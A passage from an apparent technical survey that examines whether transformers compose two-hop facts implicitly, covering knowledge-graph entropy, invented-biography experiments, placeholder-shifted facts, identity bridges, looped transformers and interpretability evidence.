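Here N is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. The term log λ is the most information per step that a random walk can produce about the next entity, and Hᵣ is the corresponding information about relations. Each additional bit of H(G) went with about 124 more weights in the best model. For example, a graph of 10,000 entities with 8 bits per step would have an entropy of 80,000 bits, which would correspond to about 10 million weights. The straight-line fit explained 85% of the variation in the best model size, and a real knowledge graph, FB15K-237, fell close to the line.

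The result conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to, because the training conditions and the test differ. Yao and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Wang, Panda and colleagues did not. In the 2024 account of grokking, this penalty drives the switch from memorising to composing. At the usual estimate of two bits per weight, memorising 100,000 triples with 10,000 possible answers takes at most about 0.7 million weights. Nearly all the models in the size comparison could therefore memorise the whole graph, with no weight penalty to discourage it.

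The loss can also rise for a reason unrelated to composition. In FB15K-237, one head entity and relation can have many correct tails, such as the many titles listed for drama films on Netflix. As a model memorises the titles in its training data, it comes to give them nearly all the probability, which raises its loss on correct titles that the experimenters withheld. This can't happen in the tiered worlds of Yao and colleagues, where each person and relation lead to exactly one answer. The multiple-choice test avoids part of the problem because only one of its ten options is correct, and on FB15K-237 the larger models' accuracy fell only slightly.

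The test also does not establish that the better models compose facts, because it measures only how well they predict missing ones. Wang, Panda and colleagues did not look for bridge entities inside the network. Their synthetic graphs contain a few very well-connected entities, and a model that favours these may do better than the 10% expected from blind guessing without composing facts.

The group has since changed its main claim. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, 2026) describes the turning point as the smallest model that reaches the best loss when training is long but stops before the model overfits. According to the revised paper, larger models can also reach this loss, though they may overfit if training continues. On this reading, the graph determines how small a model can be, and the harm from extra weights depends on when training stops. Testing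 the role of weight decay would require training the same range of models on the same graph with and without it.

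## Invented biographies in ordinary language

Most of the results so far come from worlds in which every entity is a single token and every fact has one fixed form. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (June 2026) repeated the test with biographies of invented people in varied English. Their models could not combine facts about people whom the training text had described only one fact at a time. They conclude that implicit reasoning requires exposure to combined facts. The failure is very consistent, but they tested only one kind of query, so the conclusion is broader than the evidence supports.

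### Why each person has five biographies

The biographies follow a design from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which studied single facts. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, chosen from about 50 templates. They pretrained a GPT-2 model from random weights on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

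When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, it answered 96.6% correctly. Probes showed that the model trained on single biographies did poorly because it had linked a person's employer to the preceding text instead of to the person. A probe could hardly identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. After training on five versions, a probe could read all six attributes almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

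Karmim and colleagues therefore use five versions too, which ensures that a failure to combine two facts isn't just a failure to retrieve either of them.

### Two populations with no links between them

They gave each of their 100,000 people one friend and one enemy as well as the six attributes, and split the people into two groups of 50,000. The pretraining text includes statements that combine two facts for the exposed group, but only biographies for the unexposed group. Friends and enemies always belong to the same group, so an unexposed person is never the head, bridge or tail of a combined statement.

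Every person has eight single facts and 16 two-hop queries, since there are two possible first hops and eight possible second hops. The main model is the smallest GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 124 million weights. In most conditions, 30% of its pretraining text came from everybody's biographies and 70% from combined statements about the exposed group. Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the other 12,500 exposed people and on the unexposed group. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

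The first experiments used pretraining without any combined statements. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the model correctly answered 97% of those questions about unexposed people but only 1% of two-hop questions. Including two-hop questions in the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the exposed group but left it at 1% for the unexposed group. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the model reached 99% on two-hop questions about exposed people, but its accuracy on single-fact questions about unexposed people fell to 1%.

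### Naming the bridge or leaving it out

The researchers then compared nine ways of adding text about the exposed group. The combined statements are either sentences or triples, and they either name the bridge or leave it out:

| | Bridge unnamed | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. |
| Triple | (Marcus Halloway, friend.birthcity, Ashford) | (Marcus Halloway, friend, Delia Crane, birthcity, Ashford) |

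The triples imitate RDF, a standard format for knowledge graphs. The version with a named bridge consists of two triples joined together. Four conditions each use one of these formats, and four others mix them. The ninth, a control, adds single facts as triples but no combinations.

The table shows the share of correct answers. "Llama" is a model of matching size that was built like Meta's Llama 3 and went through the same procedure.

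| Text added about exposed people | Exposed, two-hop: GPT-2 | Exposed, two-hop: Llama | Unexposed, single facts: GPT-2 | Unexposed, single facts: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sentences, unnamed | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Sentences, named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Triples, unnamed | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Triples, named | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
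| Triples, both kinds | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Sentences, both kinds | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| All four two-hop formats | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| All four, plus single facts as triples | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Two-hop accuracy for the unexposed group has no column because it never exceeded 0.02 with either model.

Text that always names the bridge is useless for this test, probably because the model has already read "Delia Crane" by the time it has to predict "Ashford", so it needs to recall only her birth city. Text that omits her name requires the model to get from Marcus to Ashford without it, exactly as the two-hop question does.

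Karmim and colleagues also suggest that named bridges become helpful when combined with unnamed ones. In GPT-2, the combination raises accuracy from 0.54 to 0.68 for sentences but lowers it from 0.71 to 0.69 for triples. In the Llama-style model, it lowers accuracy for both, from 0.69 to 0.58 for sentences and from 0.77 to 0.74 for triples. The best mixture may do well simply because it states each answer both as a sentence and as a triple, since Allen-Zhu and Li had already shown how much rewording helps. Differences of a few points may also be due to chance, because the five runs behind each figure repeat only the fine-tuning and evaluation, not the pretraining.

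### Composition or a stored answer?

The model may have read the answers for exposed people during pretraining, so its scores on them aren't clear evidence of composition. Karmim and colleagues kept the 12,500 test people out of fine-tuning, but they don't report removing the combined statements about these people from pretraining. If the text included "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", which leaves the bridge unnamed, the model could answer the two-hop question about his friend's birth city from memory. Allen-Zhu and Li had shown that a fine-tuned model can recall facts about people who were not in its fine-tuning data.

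The problem is even clearer with triples, because the relation "friend.birthcity" has the same form as "birthcity". A model can therefore store the statement as another attribute of Marcus, without involving Delia.

The added text was long enough to contain every answer. The condition with unnamed triples has about 68 million more tokens of distinct text than the baseline, or 85 for each of the 800,000 two-hop queries about exposed people, and a single triple needs far fewer. The model also had enough capacity to store every answer. Identifying one person out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and the other attributes take fewer, so 800,000 answers need less than 14 million bits. At the usual estimate of two bits per weight, this model can hold about 248 million bits.

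The model also had little pressure to compose. The exposed group has 400,000 single facts, so the inferred-to-atomic ratio φ can't exceed 2. The lowest ratio in the 2024 grokking experiments was 3.6. The training mix of 30% biographies and 70% combined statements, which Karmim and colleagues describe as a high-supervision regime, affects how often the model rereads the statements but doesn't add different queries. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) also used two queries per fact for their exposed entities and withheld the test queries from training. Their standard eight-layer transformer stayed below 32% on new combinations of practised facts, even after 3,000 passes.

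The three-hop results also hint at recall rather than composition. A model that composes facts could go from Marcus to his friend and then use a stored two-hop statement about her, but three-hop accuracy for exposed people was only 0.01 or 0.02 in every GPT-2 condition. This doesn't prove recall, because the combined statements in pretraining had only two hops, and the models of Yao and colleagues also needed many training examples of each length.

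One of the study's analyses should help decide the matter, but its result conflicts with the overall accuracy. The analysis measures how often the model answers a two-hop question correctly when it also answers both single-fact questions correctly. For exposed people and the mixture of all four formats, this rate is 0.60, while the overall accuracy is 0.76. The same model answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people correctly, so almost every two-hop question should meet the condition. The two figures should therefore be nearly equal, and they can't both describe the same set of answers.

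A direct test, equivalent to an ID–ID test, would be to delete a random sample of the combined statements about exposed people before pretraining, then ask the model for those combinations. Until someone runs it, 0.76 is best read as the rate at which the model can retrieve a two-hop answer that its training text may well have contained.

### What the lens found at the word "friend"

Karmim and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for the bridge at the position of "friend" in questions such as "What is the birth date of John's friend?" They could do this only for the roughly two thirds of examples in which the friend's name is one token.

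After training on sentences with named bridges, the model gave the correct name a high probability at that position but almost never answered the question correctly. When it was trained on unnamed triples instead, it answered most questions about exposed people, even though the probability of the correct name stayed close to a random baseline. In the symbolic models, too, the bridge could be readable without being usable.

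After training with unnamed bridges, the friend's name is not readable at "friend", which fits recall but is only weak evidence for it. In the symbolic models, training on single facts makes the bridge readable at this position. In an English question, though, the token after "friend" is a question mark, so a model could identify the friend without making the name readable there. Text with named bridges puts the name right after "friend", which probably explains the high probabilities.

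More surprisingly, the curves are almost identical for exposed and unexposed people. The training text included phrases like "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane" only for the exposed group, but the model also predicted the right names after "friend" for the other group. It had therefore learned something about the wording that applied to everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect with single facts. When they gave only some people several differently worded biographies, the model also answered questions about the remaining people much better. In the study of two-hop questions, this transfer extends to the friend's name but not to the friend's birth city.

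### Whether the model knows the unexposed facts

A model can't combine facts it has forgotten, and in several conditions GPT-2 had forgotten many. It answered only 40% of single-fact questions about unexposed people in the unnamed-triples condition and 37% in the named-triples condition. Forgetting could partly explain the two-hop failure in these conditions.

Losses are likely to be worst for facts about friends, which matter most here. In the mixture of all four formats, the model named a person's friend correctly 60% of the time, down from 86% without combined statements, while its accuracy on birth cities fell only from 97% to 94%. Karmim and colleagues explain that a friend is one of 100,000 names, many of which share a first name, whereas most other attributes have far fewer possible values. They label these as results for exposed people, but the scores in the mixture average about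 82%, which matches the unexposed group's score in that condition and is far from the exposed group's 99%.

The Llama-style model's results largely remove this doubt. With unnamed triples, it correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about unexposed people but only 1% of two-hop questions. The eight kinds of single-fact question are equally common, so even if all its errors were on the question about friends, the model must know roughly nine in ten friends. Missing facts therefore can't explain the failure. GPT-2 also failed every two-hop question about unexposed people for which it knew both facts, in every condition, although the study doesn't report how many such questions there were.

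It is less clear why GPT-2 lost so many facts. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the combined statements left too little room for biographies, but that can't be the whole explanation. The mixtures containing sentences or triples with unnamed bridges were both 30% biographies, yet single-fact accuracy was 0.75 with one and 0.40 with the other. With every format included, biographies made up only about 15% of the text and accuracy was 0.80. Two models trained on the same mixture scored 0.40 and 0.99, which suggests that the result depends on details of the network or on chance in a single pretraining run.

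### How far the evidence supports necessity

These results are good evidence that adding combined statements about some people doesn't enable a standard transformer to combine facts about entirely different people. The evidence for the stronger claim, that exposure is necessary, has several gaps.

No friendship or enmity links the exposed and unexposed groups, so every two-hop query about an unexposed person uses two unexposed facts and is equivalent to an OOD–OOD query. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that standard transformers eventually answer OOD–ID queries in the symbolic setting. The equivalent here would be a query about where an unexposed person's exposed friend was born, but no unexposed person has an exposed friend. Adding a few friendships between the groups, while keeping them out of the combined statements, would allow this test.

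The separation is also more extreme than in the random graphs. An entity with an OOD fact in those graphs still serves as a bridge for other relations during training, while an unexposed person in the biography world never serves as a bridge at all. A model's failure on unexposed people is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle someone who is well known apart from one isolated fact, which is probably a common situation in ordinary text.

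All nine formats change only the training text about exposed people, while unexposed people always get the same five biographies. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that some other change to the training data could make up for missing exposure. In symbolic data, Venuto and Venuto obtained correct OOD–OOD answers by presenting the single facts in another format, without adding any statements that combined them. Changing the network can also work. Some of Zhang and Chen's modified looped transformers, trained only on the answers, succeed on a group of entities that never appeared in a two-hop training query.

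The effect of model size is mostly untested. Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights, and all three scored 0.01 on two-hop questions about unexposed people, while answering 93% or 94% of the single-fact questions. But these models had read no combined statements about anybody. The comparison shows that larger models don't start composing facts from biographies alone, but not whether a larger model that had practised on the exposed group would also compose facts about the unexposed group. Karmim and colleagues argue that extra weights can't supply a missing training signal, but they assume that the signal has to come from the same people, which is the point in dispute.

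## Presenting isolated facts in a different format

Karmim and colleagues varied only what their models read about exposed people. Two other studies changed how a standard transformer learns isolated facts, without adding any two-hop query that uses them. Venuto and Venuto repeated every fact behind a placeholder token, and their model learned to combine OOD facts. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, trained models to map each bridge entity to itself and obtained correct two-hop answers without any two-hop training. But they conclude that the simplest of these answers come from a direct association between head and tail.

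### A placeholder in front of each fact

In the two-stage circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the network holds the bridge at the second position of the query and combines it with the relation at the third. A single fact is one token shorter, so its relation never reaches the third position. Venuto and Venuto add a second version of each fact that starts with a placeholder:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
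|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | Dev | city | **Rome** | |
| Shifted fact | placeholder | Dev | city | **Rome** |
| Two-hop query | Finn | friend | city | **Rome** |

The answers are in bold. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the token at each position, so the network receives different inputs for "city" in second place and "city" in third place. The shifted fact puts "city" in the same position as in the query, and puts Dev in the position where the network should hold the bridge after reading "Finn, friend". The placeholder carries no information and does not count toward the training loss.

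Training also includes every fact in its ordinary form, and the two-hop training queries still combine only ID facts. The main graph has 200 entities, 20 relations and 20 facts per entity, which makes 4,000 facts, of which 200 are OOD. At φ = 12.6 there are about 47,900 two-hop training queries, or two thirds of all possible ID–ID queries.

With the ordinary training data, OOD accuracy stayed near zero. With the shifted facts, it rose late in training, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%. In the six-person world, the model trained on the shifted facts would correctly name the city of Finn's friend.

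Venuto and Venuto used only OOD–OOD queries for the OOD test, and a graph of this size should contain only about 200 of them. They did not test the two mixed types. A model that answers OOD–OOD queries can presumably answer the mixed ones too, but tracking all four types during training would have shown which hop became usable first.

On the original graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, OOD accuracy began to rise much later than on the small graph and had not reached 100% when training stopped after the same number of steps. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the remaining gap, but they lacked the computing power to try. The large graph is also sparser. Its entities have facts for only a tenth of the relations, while every entity in the small graph has a fact for every relation.

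This is a small, very recent preprint based on thesis research, and it reports no repeated runs. The main result is striking enough to need replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Why shifting only the isolated facts fails

The obvious explanation is that the model failed on OOD facts because it had never seen them in the right position. Venuto and Venuto tested this by removing one part of the new training data at a time:

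| Change to the training data | Result on the small graph |
|---|---|
| Shift only the OOD facts | OOD queries fail |
| Shift all ID facts but only some OOD facts | OOD queries partly succeed |
| Shift all facts but remove the two-hop queries | ID and OOD queries both fail |

The failure in the first row rules out position alone as the explanation. It also rules out repetition alone, because the OOD facts appeared in both versions.

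Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shifted ID facts connect the new format to the two-hop queries. The six-person world shows how this could work. The training data include the two-hop query "Cara, friend, friend", whose answer is Ben because Cara's friend is Dev and Dev's friend is Ben. The shifted fact "placeholder, Dev, friend" also leads to Ben. So "Cara, friend" and "placeholder, Dev" give the same result when followed by "friend". With enough such examples, the network can learn to represent both openings by one state that stands for Dev. From the shifted fact about Dev's city, it then learns what to produce when "city" follows that state, which also gives the right answer for the city of Cara's friend.

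This is the kind of substitution that Chang and colleagues described, except that it uses the second atomic fact. It would explain the results of all three ablations. If only OOD facts are shifted, the example with Dev's friend is missing, and the network has no data from which to learn that "placeholder, Dev" and "Cara, friend" are equivalent. If the two-hop queries are missing, the network never has to use "Cara, friend" as an opening. If only some OOD facts are shifted, the model should fail on exactly those queries whose second fact was not shifted. Venuto and Venuto report only overall accuracy for that condition, so this last prediction is untested.

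On the large graph, shifting only some of the OOD facts produced no OOD success. This may be another case of slow learning, as Venuto and Venuto acknowledge, but the partial success on the small graph has not been reproduced at the original scale.

### The right position and the right layers

The placeholder moves Dev to the right position but not to the right layer. Dev is still an input token in the shifted fact, so the lower layers could retrieve Rome immediately, as they do for an ordinary fact, and the upper layers would learn nothing new. The main result suggests that this didn't happen, but Venuto and Venuto did not examine the network's internal computations.

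Zhang and colleagues tried the more direct approach of training the upper layers themselves. After each pass over the ordinary data, they took every fact, ID and OOD, fed the input vectors for its entity and relation straight into the fifth of eight layers, and trained the upper four to produce the right answer. Accuracy on ID–OOD queries rose from almost zero in a standard model to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that the second hop fails because the upper layers have not learned the isolated facts.

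But OOD–OOD accuracy reached only about 4%, and OOD–ID accuracy was about 6%, compared with over 80% after standard training. The extra training had repaired the second hop but damaged the first. Zhang and colleagues suspected that learning the same facts in two forms caused the interference, so they removed the ordinary single facts and trained the lower and upper halves on them separately. ID–OOD accuracy stayed high, while OOD–ID accuracy rose to 25% and OOD–OOD accuracy to 15%.

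They had more success when they waited until the standard model had learned to answer OOD–ID queries. They collected its layer 5 states for each entity and relation from two-hop training queries. They then used these states to train layers 6 to 8 on the OOD facts, alternating with ordinary training. Both ID–OOD and OOD–OOD accuracy improved substantially within 7,750 steps, after an initial 3.5 million steps of training.

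An OOD–OOD query thus requires the upper layers to store the second fact and to receive the bridge from the first fact in a form they can use. Either condition can hold without the other. If Venuto and Venuto's model composes facts, its training data must have produced both conditions, without anyone choosing the layers.

### Training the model to repeat the bridge

For each bridge entity, Lin and colleagues add a training example that is even simpler than a shifted fact. The input and the correct output are both that entity, so given "Dev", the model should answer "Dev". They call this an identity bridge. Unless they state otherwise, they train only on these examples and single facts, so every two-hop test query is OOD–OOD.

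Their world is also simpler than the random graphs. Heads, bridges and tails are three separate groups, and the two hops use different relations. For example, Finn would have a friend but no city of his own, and Dev would have a city but no friend. The easiest version has one relation for each hop, so each head leads to one bridge and each bridge to one tail.

In that version, standard GPT-2 models performed well on two-hop queries when the training data included the identity examples and failed without them.

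To explain this, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler model that behaves similarly. Each input token has a fixed list of scores, one for every possible answer, and the model adds up the lists of all the tokens in the query:

score(Rome) = W(Finn, Rome) + W(friend, Rome) + W(city, Rome)

The model outputs whichever answer has the highest total. It can't look up Dev and then look up his city, because it has only one step, and it gives the same answer if the tokens are reordered. Yet with identity examples it also gets the two-hop queries right, so correct OOD answers do not require composition, at least in the easiest version of the task.

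The lists show how the model succeeds. The relation tokens only select a group. "Friend" raises the scores of all bridges and lowers those of all tails, while "city" does the opposite. Finn's own list then determines which city scores highest. It ranks Rome above the other cities, although no training example contains both Finn and Rome.

### Why the cheapest solution links the head to the answer

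Many sets of lists would fit the training data, and Lin and colleagues argue that training by gradient descent prefers one in which a few patterns recur. In mathematical terms, it favours a table of scores W with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Their proof compares these norms for the whole table, but the main effect is visible in the four entries that concern Finn and Dev:

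| | Finn's list | Dev's list |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Dev | 1 | 1 |
| Score for Rome | x | 1 |

Each score is relative to the other members of the same group, and 1 is the smallest value that satisfies the training examples. Finn's score for Dev comes from the fact about his friend. Dev's score for Rome comes from the fact about his city, and his score for himself comes from the identity example. The training data doesn't determine x, Finn's score for Rome.

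The nuclear norm of this small table is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

At x = 0 it is √5, or about 2.24. Its minimum is 2, at x = 1, where the two lists are identical. The solution that minimizes it therefore gives Finn the same preference for Rome as Dev.

Without the identity example, Dev's score for himself can be zero. The norm is then √(4 + x²), which has its minimum of 2 at x = 0, so linking Finn to Rome doesn't reduce it. For the full table, Lin and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest score with identity examples if there are enough entities, and never does without them. They assume that training reaches the table with the smallest norm, and support this by comparing the predicted scores with those of trained models.

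Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, give a similar explanation, treating the task as an analogy. In their theory, a model that learns that two entities share one property comes to represent them alike, and then transfers other properties from one to the other. The identity example gives Finn and Dev a shared property, because both now lead to "Dev", so Dev's city transfers to Finn. Their model has trainable attention, which the additive model lacks, but is still far simpler than a full transformer.

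Xu and colleagues point out that analogies can produce false conclusions. Here, the transfer amounts to treating Finn as if he lived in Rome. This does no harm in the world of Lin and colleagues, because heads have no cities there, but in an ordinary knowledge graph it would contradict the training data whenever Finn lives somewhere else.

Lin and colleagues looked for the same association in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts and then used prompts that leave out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace rose along with accuracy on the full two-hop question, and rose only slightly where the model still answered that question wrong. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models also rely on a direct link from subject to answer. This evidence is ambiguous because a model might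 process such an odd prompt by retrieving the author. Adding identity examples barely changed these models' accuracy, possibly because they had already learned to repeat names during pretraining.

### What happens with more relations

A direct association works less well when a head has several possible answers. Suppose Finn has a friend, a teacher and a neighbour, who live in three different cities. His list of scores may favour all three cities, but it doesn't indicate which one his teacher lives in. A model that used only this list would be right a third of the time.

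Lin and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of first relations, C, while keeping a single second relation. Accuracy fell as C grew, in much the same way for the standard GPT-2 and the additive model. This suggests that GPT-2 relied on the same kind of association, even though it has enough layers to do more.

Lin and colleagues slowed the decline by starting training with smaller random weights or by using stronger weight decay. A GPT-2 with small initial weights scored above 1/C, the accuracy expected from picking at random among a head's C answers, so it must have used the first relation to choose between them. In these models, the state after "Finn, teacher" also became more similar to the state for the teacher's own name, and accuracy rose as this similarity increased. They describe this as making more use of the bridge. The behaviour in their study thus ranges from a plain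 shortcut in the easiest task to what may be composition in the harder ones.

Longer chains are another limit. The additive model could not answer three-hop queries when trained on only single facts and identity examples. It answered them only after Lin and colleagues added two-hop examples to its training.

Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples on their small random graph and removed all two-hop queries, as Lin and colleagues had done. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on both ID–ID and OOD–OOD queries. They attribute this failure to their harder task, which has 20 relations that can appear in either hop, whereas Lin and colleagues used at most nine first relations and one second relation.

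The overlap between the groups may matter just as much. On the random graph, every entity has its own fact for every relation. If Finn lives in Oslo, the model must answer "Oslo" to "Finn, city", so a general association between Finn and Rome would conflict with that answer. Lin and colleagues use separate groups, so such conflicts can't arise.

Venuto and Venuto call their test a conceptual adaptation, not an exact reproduction. They don't report trying smaller initial weights, which Lin and colleagues found important for harder tasks. They also didn't combine identity examples with two-hop training queries. Their own format also fails without such queries, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same two-hop training.

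### Telling a correct answer from a composed one

Accuracy on OOD queries looks like good evidence of composition because the model can't have memorised the answers. Zhang and Chen go further and treat it as a measure of general composition alone, reasoning that a model couldn't answer these queries correctly by using stored two-hop answers or a second hop that works only for practised bridges.

The additive model is a counterexample. Dev is still the only connection between Finn and Rome in the training data, but the model uses that connection during training rather than when it answers the query. By then, its weights already link Finn to Rome. So even if a model could only have learned an answer through the bridge, that does not show that it retrieves the bridge when it answers.

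How far this objection applies depends on the task. On Venuto and Venuto's small graph, the head and second relation together leave about 20 possible answers, one for each first relation. A model that relied only on an association between head and answer would score around 5%, so the model's complete accuracy rules out that shortcut. The ablations also count against a shortcut learned from single facts alone, since the model failed when its training lacked two-hop queries. Composition is the most plausible explanation of Venuto and Venuto's main result.

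Causal tests could confirm it, but Venuto and Venuto report only accuracy. The account based on interchangeable openings suggests one such test, which is to run the model on the shifted fact "placeholder, Dev, city", save the middle-layer state at "Dev", and paste it over the state at "friend" in the query about the city of Eva's friend. If the two formats share a representation, the answer should change from Lima to Rome. Repeating the swap with the state from "Finn, friend" would show whether the model also finds Dev when it has learned about him only from an isolated fact. Blocking attention in the upper layers, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show whether the model looks up shifted facts there or in the lower layers.

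Lin and colleagues' evidence for their harder tasks comes from timing. In a GPT-2 with small initial weights and two first relations, the association between heads and tails appeared before the model could answer OOD queries. Accuracy rose later, as the states after the first hop aligned with the bridge. This is consistent with the model having begun to use the bridge, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on it. A patching test on the same data couldn't show this either, because with only one second relation, each bridge has only one possible answer. A transplanted state would change the output in the same way whether it represented the bridge, Dev, or already represented the answer, Rome. Distinguishing the two requires at least two second relations, so that the same transplanted state has to produce Dev's city in one query and, for example, Dev's employer in another.

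## Models that apply the same layers repeatedly

Venuto and Venuto made isolated facts usable by changing the training data. Other researchers have instead changed the network so that one set of layers performs both hops. Their looped transformers pass the vectors through the same block of layers several times.

A standard transformer stores Dev's city only in its lower layers, which is too early for the query (Finn, friend, city) because the model must first identify Dev. In a looped transformer, the first pass through the block can turn "Finn, friend" into Dev, and the second pass uses the same weights, which hold Dev's city. The model could then use a single copy of each fact for both hops. But the block learned Dev's city with the token "Dev" as input, and in the second pass its input is an internal state that it produced itself. Sharing the weights doesn't help if that state is too different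 from the token's representation.

### Sharing weights between the two halves of a network

Wang and colleagues (2024) tried a variant with shared weights, which amounts to applying one four-layer block twice. At φ = 12.6, its OOD–OOD accuracy rose above zero, but much more slowly than its ID–ID accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same design at φ = 7.2 for 1.2 million steps and tested all four types of query. They also tried a network built like Meta's Llama models, and two-hop questions in English drawn from Wikidata, a public knowledge base:

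| Network and data | ID–ID | OOD–ID | ID–OOD | OOD–OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, symbolic | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, symbolic | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

(An appendix gives lower figures for the shared-weight model, 80% on OOD–ID and 60% on OOD–OOD queries, without explaining the difference.)

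This is a large improvement over their standard transformer, which stayed near chance on the last two types. But an OOD fact still works better as the first hop than as the second. The two mixed columns differ in three of the four rows, whereas they would match if sharing weights made every fact equally available to both hops. The last column is also lower than the mixed columns would suggest. In the second row, the model scored 54%, while multiplying 99% by 83% gives 82%, the score expected if the two difficulties were independent.

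The likely reason is that the bridge state still differs from the same entity's input vector, although sharing weights brings them closer. At the end of the first pass, their cosine similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.35 at the same depth in the standard model.

Performance also varied with depth. A four-layer version, with two layers used twice, reached only about 10% on OOD–OOD queries, while versions with 16 and 24 layers did better than the eight-layer one. Deeper networks in this design also have more weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights.

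### More loops with the same weights

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) kept the weights constant and varied the number of loops, R. Their block has four layers, so R loops give an effective depth of 4R. The output of each loop is the input to the next, and the model answers after the last one. At the start of training the block leaves its input unchanged, which keeps the signals stable over many loops.

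For the two-hop test, Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 graph at φ = 7.2 and trained models with one, two, four and eight loops. The one-loop model, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, failed on OOD–OOD queries. The two-loop model learned to answer them, and its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 passes over the training data. The four-loop model took about 2,000 passes. Each of its passes requires twice as much computation, but it still finished in fewer hours. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as the two-loop model and has twice as many layers to store facts in, yet its OOD–OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Kohli and colleagues plot these accuracies without stating final values, so the 84% in the table above is the best exact figure for two passes through the same layers at this ratio.

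The four-loop model learned in three stages. It fitted its training data after roughly 100 passes, then learned to answer unseen ID–ID queries, and began to answer OOD–OOD queries only when its ID–ID accuracy was nearly perfect. The paper puts this last stage at about 2,000 passes in one place and on the order of 10,000 in another. Kohli and colleagues didn't test the mixed types, so it is unknown whether OOD–ID success comes between the last two stages, as it does in the third phase of a standard transformer.

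With the logit lens, they found that the two-loop model at first produced answers without a readable bridge. Later, the bridge became readable, with the answer appearing at a greater depth, first for ID queries and then for OOD queries. They also corrupted the head entity and first relation, restored the original state at the first relation one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. On OOD queries, restoring the state at any layer of the first loop had an effect. This shows that the answer depends on that state, but the test is weaker than the swaps of Ye and colleagues.

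In the ordinary eight-layer model, the bridge became readable on OOD queries only from layer 7 onwards, and Kohli and colleagues suggest that this is too late for the second hop. Late arrival can't be the main cause of the failure, because Wang and colleagues found the bridge by layer 5 on such queries, and standard transformers eventually answer OOD–ID queries but not ID–OOD ones.

### When the last few relations give away the answer

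Kohli and colleagues also tested whether looped models can follow chains longer than any in their training data. In their first results, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops also did well on chains of 80. This is suspicious because a four-loop model has an effective depth of only 16 layers, so it would have to look up more than two facts per layer to follow even a 40-hop chain.

They used activation patching, copying one internal state at a time from a random 60-hop query into another query of the same length and measuring how far the right answer's score fell relative to its strongest competitor's. The states at the last few relations mattered most. The model was inferring the answer from the end of the chain and making little use of the rest.

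It could do so because different paths through a graph merge. In the six-person world, only Ben, Cara and Dev are anyone's friend, so any query that ends in "friend" has one of these three as its answer, whoever it starts from.

The same happens in a larger graph. Suppose there are 200 entities and each relation leads from every entity to a randomly chosen one. Some entities will have several arrows pointing at them and others none. If m entities are possible before a relation, the expected number afterwards is about

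200 × (1 − (1 − 1/200)^m)

Starting with all 200 and applying this repeatedly gives the number of possible answers when only the relations are known:

| Relations in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each relation is a random function | 127 | 94 | 75 | 63 |
| Each relation is a permutation | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Chains do merge in this way, but slowly. Two chains that start from different entities and follow the same relations have a 1 in 200 chance of meeting at each step, so about 5% of pairs have met after ten steps and about 26% after 60. This is too few for a short ending to nearly determine the answer, as it did in the first dataset.

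Gaps in the relations would have a much stronger effect. Suppose each relation applies to only one entity in ten. A chain can continue only from an entity that has the next relation, so about 20 of the 200 entities could start the last three relations. Apart from the true path, about two paths on average would continue through the second relation and 0.2 through the third, so these three relations would usually leave one possible answer. Kohli and colleagues don't say whether their first graph had such gaps, but they stress that every relation in the graph that replaced it covers every entity.

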